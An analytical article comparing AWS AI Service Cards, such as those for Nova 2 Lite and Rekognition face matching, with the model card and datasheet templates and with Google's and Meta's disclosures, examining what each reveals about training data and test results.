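# AWS AI Service Cards compared with model cards: what they disclose and what they leave out

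## What service cards, model cards and datasheets are

An AI Service Card is a public document in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one of its AI services or models. It explains what customers can use the service or model for, what its limitations are, how AWS designed and tested it, and how to deploy it. AWS published the first three cards on 30 November 2022. By then, researchers had been arguing for several years that AI products should come with standard documentation, and two of their proposals had become the usual points of reference. One is the model card, a short report on a trained model with test results for separate groups, and the other is the datasheet for datasets, a set of questions that the makers of a dataset answer about its origin, contents and upkeep.

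AWS borrowed the word "card" but adopted neither template. The templates are still useful for judging a service card because they set out what a buyer, or someone affected by a system, would need to know.

### The launch

AWS (2022) released three cards. One covers face matching in Amazon Rekognition, which compares faces in images to judge whether they belong to the same person. Another covers AnalyzeID, the part of Amazon Textract that extracts text from identity documents. The third covers the batch mode of Amazon Transcribe, which turns audio files into text, and only for US English. AWS kept the scope narrow on purpose, so the Rekognition card covers only face matching and not the other things the service does with images.

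Dastin and Dave (2022), in *Amazon to warn customers on limitations of its AI*, reported for Reuters that Amazon started its service cards with software that touches on sensitive demographic issues. In 2019, the company had contested a study that found Rekognition struggled to identify the gender of people with darker skin. In 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, it had suspended police use of its facial recognition software. Michael Kearns, a University of Pennsylvania professor and scholar at Amazon, said that Amazon first audited its software for privacy and fairness, then decided to publish the cards, with regulation expected.

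AWS named customers, technologists, researchers and "other stakeholders" as the audience in its launch post, but the cards mostly address business customers who build the service into their own products. In the post's example, a company wants to transcribe an international neuroscience conference. It can learn from the card that Transcribe is designed for general-purpose vocabulary, and then add a custom list of scientific terms.

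### What goes into a card

Every card has four main parts. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* is a good example. It covers the 2 December 2025 release of Nova 2 Lite, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which customers build applications).

The overview explains the basic concepts and what counts as a good result. AWS calls an output of Nova 2 Lite "effective" if a skilled human evaluator finds that it is coherent, does not contradict the facts in the prompt, contains no toxic or unsafe language, and leaves out no product information. The criteria include product information because AWS's example is a catalogue entry for trash bags. AWS tells customers who use the model for other tasks to write different criteria.

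In the next section, on intended use cases and limitations, AWS lists capabilities, explains the trash-bag example and rules out some uses. Nova 2 Lite is not intended for opinions or specialised advice in fields such as medicine, law or finance. It supports more than 200 languages, but AWS optimised it for 15 and intends its guardrails only for those.

The design part is the longest and starts by describing how the service works. The service filters the user's prompt, may add material such as web search results, generates an answer, filters that answer and returns it. Because the card describes the whole service, including the filters, a customer would learn less from it about the model itself. AWS then explains its testing, gives some results, and discusses what it calls the dimensions of responsible AI. At launch these were fairness and bias, explainability, privacy and security, robustness,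 governance, and transparency. Later cards add safety, controllability (the ability to steer and monitor the system) and veracity (whether its outputs are correct).

The card ends with deployment advice. For Nova 2 Lite, this includes guidance on settings, prompt wording and human review. AWS recommends human review where a decision affects someone's rights or access to essential services. It also advises customers to retest when their inputs change or a new version comes out.

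AWS uses its service cards partly to tell customers to do their own testing, beginning in the first paragraph. The *Amazon Textract AnalyzeID* card, one of the original three, opens with the same standard text as the Nova 2 Lite card, including the recommendation that customers assess any service on their own content for each use case. In the launch post, AWS described its own example results as "just a starting point".

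### From face matching to foundation models

The second batch came a year later. It included Titan Text, one of Amazon's own generative models, along with narrower services such as Rekognition Face Liveness and HealthScribe (AWS Community, *AWS AI Service Cards*, 2023). In December 2024 AWS announced five more cards, all for generative or related models: one for the video generator Nova Reel, one for the image generator Nova Canvas, one shared by Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, and two for models in the older Titan family.

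AWS went on to publish service cards for more of its Nova range. *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* dates from October 2025, and *Amazon Nova Act* extended the cards to software agents. AWS has widened its official definition accordingly, and its *Resources that promote AI transparency* describes the cards as covering "AI services and models".

On 1 December 2026, Amazon introduced its newest model, Ergo, for software engineering and agent work, and released the weights so that customers can run it on their own hardware (Amazon, 2026). Amazon has given Ergo a "Model card" page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but it is unclear whether Ergo will also get an AI Service Card. Much of a service card describes things that AWS operates, such as filters and abuse detection, which customers don't get when they download the weights.

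### The model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should release a one- to two-page record with it. Most people date the paper to 2019 because they presented it at a conference that January. They complained that systematic errors in commercial systems had come to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. They intended the card for developers, buyers and policymakers, and also for "impacted individuals", who might use it to pursue remedies. AWS has a narrower readership in mind, mainly its business customers.

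The template has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled it in for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What belongs there | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, uses out of scope | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles; not for detecting emotion |
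| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may affect performance | Gender and age; skin type, camera and lighting also relevant, but absent from the data |
| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
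| Training data | The same detail, where possible | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for single factors and for combinations | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and harms, mitigations | Faces of public figures only; no new information about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, groups missing from the tests | No data on race or skin type; gender only as male or not male |

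Quantitative analyses are central to the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues call for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. They want results for single characteristics (unitary results) and for combinations of them (intersectional results).

An invented example shows why the combinations matter. Suppose a system guesses gender from photographs, and a tester tries it on 100 lighter-skinned men, 100 lighter-skinned women, 100 darker-skinned men and 100 darker-skinned women. It makes 1, 7, 7 and 33 errors, an average error rate of 12%. Splitting the results by skin tone gives 4% for lighter and 20% for darker skin, and splitting them by gender gives 4% for men and 20% for women. Only the intersectional results show that the system is wrong about a third of the time for darker-skinned women. *Datasheets for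 Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a study with a similar result, in which three commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates of up to 33% on darker-skinned women.

Ideally, a model card would contain as much about the training data as about the test data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the training data may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement. In that case they ask for at least basic details of how the data are distributed over groups, plus anything else that would help a reader guess at the model's biases. Their own second example, a card for a toxic-comment classifier trained on proprietary data, arguably doesn't meet even this minimum. It lists sources such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times* and explains the labelling, but gives no breakdown by group.

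"Model Cards for Model Reporting" sets a stricter standard for test data, asking that evaluation sets include some that outsiders can obtain and use. It also acknowledges that a model card is only as accurate as its creator is honest. It says that anyone is unlikely to standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results soon, so it recommends other checks as well, such as third-party audits.

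### Datasheets for datasets

Gebru and colleagues took their idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version for datasets has seven groups of questions, roughly in the order of a dataset's life:

- **Motivation:** why the dataset exists, who created it and who paid.
- **Composition:** what the items in it represent, how many there are, which subpopulations it identifies, and whether it holds confidential or sensitive material.
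- **Collection process:** how the data came in, what the collectors earned, and whether the people in the data knew, consented and could withdraw.
- **Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:** what the makers did to the raw data and whether they kept a copy.
- **Uses:** what people have done with the dataset so far, and what nobody should do with it.
- **Distribution:** who gets it, when, and under what licence.
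- **Maintenance:** who looks after it, how to reach them, and what happens to errors and old versions.

Gebru and colleagues spent about a year refining the datasheet questions, partly with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid answering the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other questions. They also reworded questions to discourage a bare yes or no. They conceded that an honest datasheet could expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information, and they did not intend it as proof of what a dataset contains.

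Both templates have lasted. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that Hugging Face has adopted model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that no organisation should admit a training dataset to its registry without a datasheet. AWS's cards, though, are probably most similar to a less famous format, the "factsheets" that IBM researchers proposed in 2018, which also document AI services.

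### Three AWS documents with similar names

AWS uses "card" for at least three things, and a search for "Amazon model card" can turn up any of them.

AWS publishes AI Service Cards to describe its own services. SageMaker Model Cards, which it launched on the same day in 2022, are a tool for customers who build their own models on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform. The customer fills in the fields and decides who sees the result. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Cards* lists fields for intended uses, training details, evaluation results, ethical considerations and a risk rating of low, medium, high or unknown. The customer can export the card as a PDF, and any edit other than a change of approval status creates a new version, which gives auditors a record of the changes. These cards are much closer to the 2018 template than AWS's service cards are, but they disclose nothing about Amazon's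 models.

The remaining kind is a reference page in the user guide for Bedrock, the AWS platform that hosts foundation models. One of these "model card" pages, *Nova 2 Lite*, gives developers the launch date, the knowledge cutoff, the maximum length of inputs and outputs, and long tables of regions and endpoints. AWS puts information about the model's development and performance elsewhere, and the page links to it with the confusing label "model/service card".

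### Reception in 2022

Early comments were favorable, with reservations about how late the cards came. Svetlana Sicular, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told VentureBeat that Amazon had in the past "denied responsible AI" and fallen behind Microsoft and Google. She took the cards as a sign that Amazon was catching up, partly for competitive reasons, and called them "very good first steps". Krishnaram Kenthapadi, chief scientist at Fiddler AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring models, saw them as a continuation of datasheets, model cards and factsheets, and as a step in the right direction. *Transparency for AI as a Service*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, also praised the cards and expressed hope for cards on more models.

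Dastin and Dave pointed out that IBM had published such warnings years earlier, and that Google had given more detail about the datasets behind some of its AI. Kearns expected Amazon's cards to become more detailed over time. That would not resolve the objection of Jessica Newman, who directed the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley. She said the public should not have to depend on "the goodwill of companies" for basic facts about systems with so much influence on people's lives, and she called for more industry standards.

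## Amazon's cards read beside the templates and beside Google's and Meta's documents

AWS's Nova 2 Lite card is strong on how to use the model but weak on what went into it. Comparing the card with the nine sections of the model card template makes the gaps easy to see.

### The nine sections

AWS fully covers the section on intended use. It names enterprise customers as the users, lists what the model can do, and rules out certain uses, including any practice the EU AI Act prohibits.

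The card also meets the letter of the template's section on model details. AWS gives the developer, the release date, the contract terms and the type of model, which is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It also lists the stages of training, which are pre-training on a large body of data, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It leaves out the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts, whose total is the usual measure of a model's size), but Mitchell and colleagues never asked for that number, and they didn't want the section to force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Their examples were small models such as a smile detector, for which "convolutional neural network" was a fairly useful description in 2018. "Transformer" is less useful because it fits nearly every large language model on the market.

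Among many caveats, AWS warns that the model's answers can sound more confident than is justified, and that small changes in a prompt's wording, or even in the order of its examples, can change the answer. The template also calls for a list of relevant groups missing from the tests, which AWS doesn't provide.

Four other sections get partial answers. For factors, AWS lists many ways in which prompts differ, such as slang, dialect and bad spelling. It acknowledges that the training data don't cover all dialects, cultures and regions, but names none that the model handles badly. For metrics, it describes a demanding measure of robustness. Testers change a prompt slightly without changing its meaning, and the model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. AWS doesn't publish the score. The evaluation data are mostly Amazon's own, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. Under ethical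 considerations, AWS covers many harms and safeguards, from child safety to weapons, but doesn't say whether the model uses sensitive data, which is the template's first question in that section.

That leaves quantitative analyses and training data. AWS publishes a few overall percentages from its safety and fairness tests instead of the disaggregated results central to the model card proposal. It reported a single figure even for one test whose prompts it had sorted into categories such as violence and hate symbols.

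Developers can report group results for text models as well as for face matching, even though they don't know who is typing. In their card for the toxic-comment classifier, Mitchell and colleagues used a test set that puts different identity terms into the same template sentences, and compared the results. The first version of the classifier did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth version's results were much more even across terms. AWS could run a similar test on Nova 2 Lite.

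### One clause on training data

AWS describes the sources of the training data in only one clause of the card, saying they include "licensed and proprietary data, open source datasets, and publicly available data where appropriate".

This answers hardly any of the questions in a datasheet. Some of those questions matter little here, since AWS doesn't distribute the dataset and customers don't need to know who maintains it. The questions about composition and collection matter more, but AWS doesn't disclose how much data it used, in what proportions, or from which datasets and licensors. It also doesn't say whether the people who appear in the data knew about it or agreed.

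It doesn't explain "proprietary" either. AWS promises not to train its Bedrock models on customers' Bedrock inputs or outputs, which is probably what customers most want to know. But a reader can't tell whether the proprietary data include, for instance, reviews from Amazon's shop or Alexa recordings.

AWS also falls short of the more lenient minimum that Mitchell and colleagues set for proprietary data, which starts with a basic breakdown by group. The closest it comes is its list of 15 optimised languages, which at least lets a customer who works in Polish see that Polish isn't one of them. But AWS doesn't give each language's share of the data, or any breakdown by country, age or other grouping.

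### Where AWS goes further than the template

The model card template by Mitchell and colleagues ends with space for a few lines of recommendations. AWS's cards have a long section on deployment, with examples that are more concrete than anything in the template.

In the trash-bag example, AWS says that readers of the catalogue want accurate descriptions without embellishment, suppliers want fair ones, and the operator wants them all in the same style. AWS then follows the workflow from the supplier's list of features to the shoppers' returns and reviews, and lists the kinds of error to look for.

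Another example helps explain why AWS publishes so few general results. Two companies use Nova 2 Lite to email meeting summaries to attendees. One gives the model an automatic transcript, with transcription errors and digressions. The other gives it notes that participants typed, with typos and conflicting accounts of the main points. Although the task is the same, the model will probably make different errors in each case, so AWS recommends that customers test on their own material.

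AWS also discloses a limitation of "extended thinking", an optional mode in which the model works through a problem before it answers. AWS charges for this reasoning but hides the text, which some customers won't like. It advises anyone who needs to see the reasoning for debugging or audits to consider this carefully.

### The Nova technical reports

Amazon also describes Nova in technical reports, and AWS refers readers of the service card to one of them. Amazon labels these reports "Technical Report and Model Card", which adds a fourth kind of "card" to the three that AWS already has.

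*Amazon Nova 2*, the technical report on the generation that includes Nova 2 Lite, supplies much of what a buyer would miss in the service card. It gives scores on named public benchmarks alongside those of competing models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including some on which Nova 2 Lite does worse. It also prints many of the prompts Amazon used, and Amazon has published some of the test material on Hugging Face, such as 1,000 prompts for comparing image generators. The report's disclosure of evaluation data is much closer than the service card's to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

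Amazon even published some results by language for its speech model Nova 2 Sonic. Listeners compared the model's spoken answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. With ties counted as half a win, they preferred Nova's masculine American English voice 54% of the time but its masculine Portuguese voice only 26% of the time. Amazon deserves credit for publishing the Portuguese figure. These results are for Amazon's synthetic voices, though, not for groups of users. When Amazon tested how well Nova 2 Sonic understands accented English, it published only the average error rate. Speech recognition is one of the cases for which Mitchell and colleagues specifically suggested comparing error rates between groups.

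The Nova 2 report discloses almost nothing about how Amazon trained the models. It doesn't describe the training data or give a parameter count or a figure for computing power. A customer has to go back to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, which covers the first generation. In that report, Amazon (2025) describes the data sources in nearly the same words as in the service card. Amazon adds that the data cover more than 200 languages and that it removes or de-identifies certain types of personal data "when feasible".

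Amazon also names the chips it used, which were its own Trainium1 and Nvidia's A100 and H100. It reports that restarting training on the Trainium clusters after a failure took 6.5 minutes on average. But its account of the training infrastructure omits the number of chips and the hours they ran, so readers can't calculate the total computing used or estimate the emissions from it.

So anyone who reads only the service card will underestimate how much Amazon has published about performance. On training data, they won't miss much.

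### Google and Meta

Google also spreads its disclosure over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is an index of more than 50 cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon that Google updated in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the same model's safeguards, monitoring after launch, tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers readers who want more detail to the technical report.

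Google's cards also refer to one another. A developer who wants to know the architecture of Gemini 3.7 Flash has to open five of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which refers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*. That card refers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which refers to the last in the chain, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash cards also refer back towards the 3 Pro card for training data. AWS service cards repeat more material, but a customer can read each one on its own.

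Google has also been criticized. In 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any documentation of its safety tests. A six-page model card followed, but Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called its information on those tests "meager", Fortune reported. Meta's card for Llama 4, of similar length, also drew criticism. Google has since tried to improve, and in the Gemini 3 Pro card Google DeepMind promised more information about training data and intended uses than in earlier cards. Google also lets website owners use a setting called Google-Extended to keep content it crawls out of the training of future Gemini models, according to the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). AWS's card offers no equivalent.

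Meta's disclosures about training data changed considerably between Llama models. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, compares the early cards. For the first LLaMA model, Meta listed every source with its share, such as 67% from CCNet, a collection of web pages, and 4.5% each from GitHub and Wikipedia. For Llama 2, it disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", none of it from Meta's own products. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that for Llama 4, Meta used public and licensed data, public Instagram and Facebook posts, and people's conversations with Meta AI. This description is still vague about amounts, but it is more informative than Amazon's "proprietary data".

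In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark and moved away from its strategy of publishing model weights. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta claimed it could match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026), but this is a ratio, not an amount of computing.

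Meta has written a great deal about Muse Spark's safety. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, loss of control and the model's general behaviour. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on the next version, runs to more than 110 pages and has a section on the model's own feedback about its training data. Meta also has a web page that answers some datasheet-style questions about training data, for example about removing duplicates. But the answers cover Meta's AI training in general, so it is hard to know which apply to Muse Spark.

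The table compares what the three companies have disclosed in these documents. It leaves out the summaries of training content that EU law requires, although Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) give a little more information about data.

| Question | Amazon | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and sources of training data | Four broad kinds of source and more than 200 languages; no size in the service card or the Nova 2 report | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash cards refer back towards 3 Pro; opt-out setting for websites | Llama 4: public and licensed data, posts and conversations with Meta AI. Muse Spark: undisclosed at launch |
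| Architecture and parameters | Transformer; no parameter count in the service card or the Nova 2 report | Gemini 2.5: sparse mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network at a time. Later Flash cards refer back to 3 Pro | Muse Spark: undisclosed at launch |
| Training compute | First Nova models: types of chip, but no total. Nova 2: nothing | Gemini 3 Flash: Google's own chips | Muse Spark: only a comparison with Llama 4 Maverick |
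| Intended uses and advice to deployers | Worked example, excluded uses and long advice | Gemini 3 Pro card: more on intended uses than before, to help developers | Muse Spark: at launch, mainly for Meta's own apps, with access for selected partners |
| Safety tests | Some in the service card, more in the technical report | Separate report for Gemini 4 Argon | Separate reports for Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 |

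Part of the difference in advice comes from their business models. Amazon sells Nova to companies that build their own products on it, so it has many deployers to advise, while Meta put Muse Spark into its own apps first.

### Does documenting a service excuse the gaps?

AWS could defend its cards by pointing out that they describe whole services, including their filters, and that results also depend on how customers use those services, as the meeting example shows.

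Others have made similar arguments. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) cites Hind and colleagues, who observed that an AI service may combine many models trained on a variety of datasets. When Meta proposed "system cards" in 2022, it gave the example of image classifiers. The same kind of classifier can help flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier alone leaves out much of what matters. OpenAI told NTIA that a system's impact depends partly on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Google had the opposite gap in early 2024, with a model card for PaLM 2 but no such document for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it.

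This is a good argument for the deployment advice and a reasonable one against publishing a single accuracy figure for every use, but it doesn't justify saying so little about data. Nova 2 Lite is one model with filters around it, so AWS wouldn't have to sort out the datasets behind a dozen components. Customers can test the service on their own material, but they can't learn from testing what AWS licensed or whose personal data it used. According to NTIA, proponents of system cards want them in addition to the information in model cards.

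Perhaps the best reason to want more detail about the training data is in the Nova 2 Lite card, where AWS explains that its two main ways of controlling the model's behaviour are the training data and the filters. If the data matter that much to how the service behaves, the card should describe them.

AWS instead offers customers legal protection. It promises uncapped cover if someone claims that Nova's outputs infringe intellectual property, and its standard terms also cover claims about the training data. Many businesses would probably prefer this protection to a datasheet. It doesn't help a writer or photographer find out whether Amazon used their work, although AWS gives rights holders an email address for complaints.

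### How other model cards compare

AWS's cards compare well with the average model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022, the month before AWS launched its own. More than half of the models on the site had no card. A keyword search for filled-in sections found that about 74% of the existing cards had something on training, but only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Only 2% covered environmental impact, and software had generated most of those sections. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, but only 39% of them covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

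AWS's cards are almost the opposite, with pages on limitations and very little on training. This may be because developers on Hugging Face write largely for other developers, who want to adapt or reproduce a model, while AWS writes for customers who need to know what could go wrong. Most of the Hugging Face cards didn't describe their training data, either. Liang and colleagues found a description in only a third of the training sections, or about a quarter of all cards.

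The comparison makes AWS look better than it should, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face and the average card there was only 191 words long. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models and spent only about 40 minutes on each. Documenting a large model's data takes longer, but it is possible. NTIA cites the BigScience research project's language model BLOOMZ, which has a separate card describing its specific data sources.

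Comparing AWS with its actual competitors is harder. NTIA found that companies' documents varied so much in breadth and depth that readers couldn't meaningfully compare the systems, even though many developers cited the same paper by Mitchell and colleagues as their guide. Readers also couldn't easily "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". The Nova 2 Lite card has the same problem. AWS says it examines whether the model's answers are biased against particular demographic groups, but a reader can't tell whether AWS has results for each group and keeps them private, or never calculated them.

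## The test results in the cards and who checked them

AWS's strongest test evidence is in the October 2024 version of its card for Rekognition face matching. iBeta, an outside laboratory, ran the test and measured results for separate groups, which comes close to the disaggregated evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues wanted.

### iBeta's test of face matching

Rekognition converts each face into a set of numbers, compares two sets and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer chooses a threshold and treats any higher score as a match. Testers measure the true match rate, which is the share of image pairs of the same person that score above the threshold, and the true non-match rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that score below it.

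iBeta's test covered six groups by skin tone and gender, with a threshold of 95. AWS reports that the lowest true match rate in any group was 99.97185%, and the lowest true non-match rate was 99.99988%. So in the worst group, Rekognition missed about 2.8 of every 10,000 genuine pairs and wrongly matched about 1.2 of every million pairs of different people. At that rate, someone who logs in with a selfie once a day would fail about once in ten years.

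False matches are more of a problem when a customer searches a large collection. Searching a million faces involves a million comparisons, so if test conditions held, each search would return about 1.2 false matches on average. A customer who ran 1,000 such searches a day would get about 1,200 false matches a day.

Because AWS gives the worst group's results, readers know that the other five did at least as well, which is more useful than an average. But AWS doesn't say in the card which group did worst or how large the gap was. If the best group missed only 0.005% of its matches, the worst group's miss rate would have been over five times as high. Large gaps are common for false matches. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which false positive rates often varied between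 groups by factors of 10 to more than 100.

AWS also leaves out the number of images, so readers can't tell how precise the miss rate of 0.02815% is. A single miss in about 3,550 pairs of photographs of the same person would produce that rate. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 16 misses per 10,000. If iBeta used millions of such pairs, the true rate is probably very close to the published one. The false match rate implies at least 800,000 comparisons, but 1,300 photographs of different people are enough to make that many pairs.

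AWS did better on this point in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, the card for a service that checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. In one test, iBeta made 900 attempts to fool the service, with things like printed photos and 3D masks, and 300 genuine attempts. In a harder test, with silicone and latex masks among other tricks, it made 750 attacks and 250 genuine attempts. The service made no errors in either test at a threshold of 50. Since the card gives the sample sizes, a reader can work out that the true failure rate for genuine users could still be about 1%. (The same card says that AWS tries to "decrease" the rates at which the service accepts genuine users and rejects attacks, which is presumably a slip.)

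Readers can also check part of the liveness claim against a public letter about the harder test, in which iBeta (2023) gives the dates, the software version and its accreditation from a NIST programme. For face matching, the card has only AWS's summary. AWS calls iBeta "NIST-accredited" there too, but the accreditation applies to the laboratory and doesn't mean that NIST tested Rekognition.

The face matching test used high-quality photographs, with good lighting, no blur and nothing covering the face. This suits a customer who compares passport photos with careful selfies. AWS acknowledges that the error rate will probably be different for a doorway camera, which takes darker and blurrier pictures. It also suggests a threshold of about 80 for uses such as finding relatives in holiday videos, but gives no results for that threshold or that kind of image.

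### The disputes of 2018 and 2019

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80, to compare members of Congress with arrest photos. The software falsely matched 28 members, according to the ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The database held 25,000 photos, according to Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*. Amazon replied that the default was wrong for this purpose and that it recommended 99 for police work. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that Amazon ran a similar experiment at 99 and found no false matches.

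The ACLU's test compared all 535 members of Congress with mugshots, which took about 13 million comparisons. It made 28 errors, or about 2 per million, which isn't far from the 1.2 per million in the service card. The photos and thresholds were different, so the similarity doesn't mean much. But even with so few errors per comparison, the ACLU's test matched one member of Congress in 19 with a stranger's mugshot.

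The next dispute was over the MIT study of gender classification that Amazon contested in 2019. In its reply, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, AWS explained that guessing someone's gender is facial analysis, matching two faces is facial recognition, and the two use different technology. It said the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition. AWS had run its own test of gender classification on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

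Amazon was right that the MIT results couldn't show how often Rekognition confuses two people. But the researchers had found a problem in gender classification, a feature that Amazon sold, and Amazon responded with an internal test for which it gave no error rates by group. The service card covers only face matching, and excellent results there don't show how well Rekognition classifies gender.

Amazon's advice on thresholds also kept changing. *About-Face*, a timeline by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), starts with an Amazon blog post that used a threshold of 85 in a police example. After the ACLU's test, a spokesperson recommended at least 95 for police, and Amazon raised this to 99 the same day. Gizmodo then reported that one of Amazon's police clients had no minimum. The client's system showed officers the five closest faces, however poor the match, and Amazon had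 helped design this arrangement.

The service card improves on this. It gives 95 and 80 as example thresholds for two kinds of use, explains how to choose another, and mentions the moratorium on police use in criminal investigations. Amazon announced that moratorium in June 2020 for one year (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*), and it was still in the card in 2024.

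Amazon could have answered some of its critics by entering Rekognition in NIST's public evaluations. In the evaluation that Grother and colleagues reported in 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms that 99 developers, including Microsoft but not Amazon, had submitted voluntarily. That January, Amazon had said that Rekognition was a large cloud system AWS customers couldn't download, and that testing its components in isolation wouldn't show how it performed in real use. It offered to work with NIST on a test of the online service. The technical difficulty may have been real, but iBeta's later test shows that an outside laboratory can measure Rekognition's accuracy.

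NIST still publishes such comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, updated in March 2025, that shows how error rates vary by age, sex and race for algorithms that compare two photos. For searches of a whole collection of photos, NIST shows differences by sex and region of birth. AWS cites no NIST result in the Rekognition card, so a buyer can't use the card to compare Rekognition with its rivals on the same images.

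### Nova 2 Lite and the older Titan card

AWS reports three safety and fairness results for Nova 2 Lite, all on its own private sets of prompts. The model responded safely to 95.8% of 1,400 prompts designed to elicit biased answers (about 59 failures), over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses (fewer than 128 failures), and over 95% of 8,500 toxic prompts (fewer than 425 failures).

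A model that refused every request would score 100% on all three tests. To interpret the results, a customer also needs to know how often the model refuses harmless requests, but the card doesn't include that rate. AWS published it for an older model in *Amazon Titan Text Premier* (May 2024), where it also warned that making a model too cautious can make it less helpful, and gave scores on several public benchmarks.

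| What AWS tested | Titan Text Premier, May 2024 | Nova 2 Lite, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.68%, on a private set that included harmless prompts | Over 98% safe, on a private set |
| Harmless prompts refused | 2.1% | No figure |
| Toxicity | 72% accuracy on CivilComments, a public set of online comments | Over 95% safe, on a private set |
| Bias | 91% accuracy and a bias score of 4.6% on BBQ, a public set of questions | 95.8% safe, on a private set |
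| General knowledge | 90% on BoolQ, a public set of yes-or-no questions | No figure |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.80 and 0.96 (out of 1) on two public datasets | No figure |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 85% correct | No figure |
| Multi-step tasks with tools | 84% of 176 conversations | No figure |

Because BBQ is a public benchmark, a reader can look up the questions and see what the score means. The bias score runs from -100% to 100%, and zero is neutral. A model that always answered "girl" when asked who is bad at maths would push the score towards 100%. For Nova 2 Lite, a reader can't see the prompts or check what AWS counted as a safe response.

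The Titan card has gaps too. BBQ covers nine kinds of characteristic, including age, disability and religion, but AWS gave only the overall result. AWS did publish some unflattering numbers, such as the 72% on CivilComments, and a few embarrassing examples of what the model might do, such as describing a Swedish artist when asked about a person with a made-up name.

AWS may have had good reasons to drop some of these tests. BoolQ is an old benchmark, and the Nova 2 technical report has scores on newer ones. But the age of BoolQ doesn't explain why AWS left out the refusal rate. On veracity, the card says only that Nova models "perform well, given the intrinsic limitations" of the technology. It names two external benchmarks but gives no scores for them.

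Private test sets also make it hard to track progress. AWS reported that Nova Premier, an earlier model, responded safely to over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts, and that Nova 2 Lite did so for over 98% of a new set of 6,400. The newer model might be safer, or the new prompts might be easier.

### AWS's case for leaving the testing to customers

AWS tells customers to do their own testing and explains why. It says in the Rekognition card that no single dataset "provides an absolute picture of performance", because datasets differ in their mix of people, image quality and label reliability. It makes the same point about its language models. In the Titan card, AWS adds that safety depends on both the model and the test prompts, and that customers know best which prompts represent their own use.

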